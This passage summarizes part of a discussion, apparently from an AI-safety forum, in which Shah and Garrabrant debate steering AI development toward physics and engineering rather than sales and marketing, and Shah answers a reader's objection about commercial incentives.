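The proposal can therefore guide only the choice of which tasks to automate. Shah partly agreed with Garrabrant on that point, and favored steering AI toward physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing, whatever training method developers use. Another reader objected that companies will use whatever gives the best results fastest and at the lowest price. Shah replied that he and Garrabrant both knew about those incentives, and had left them out because the two of them probably agreed on their strength.
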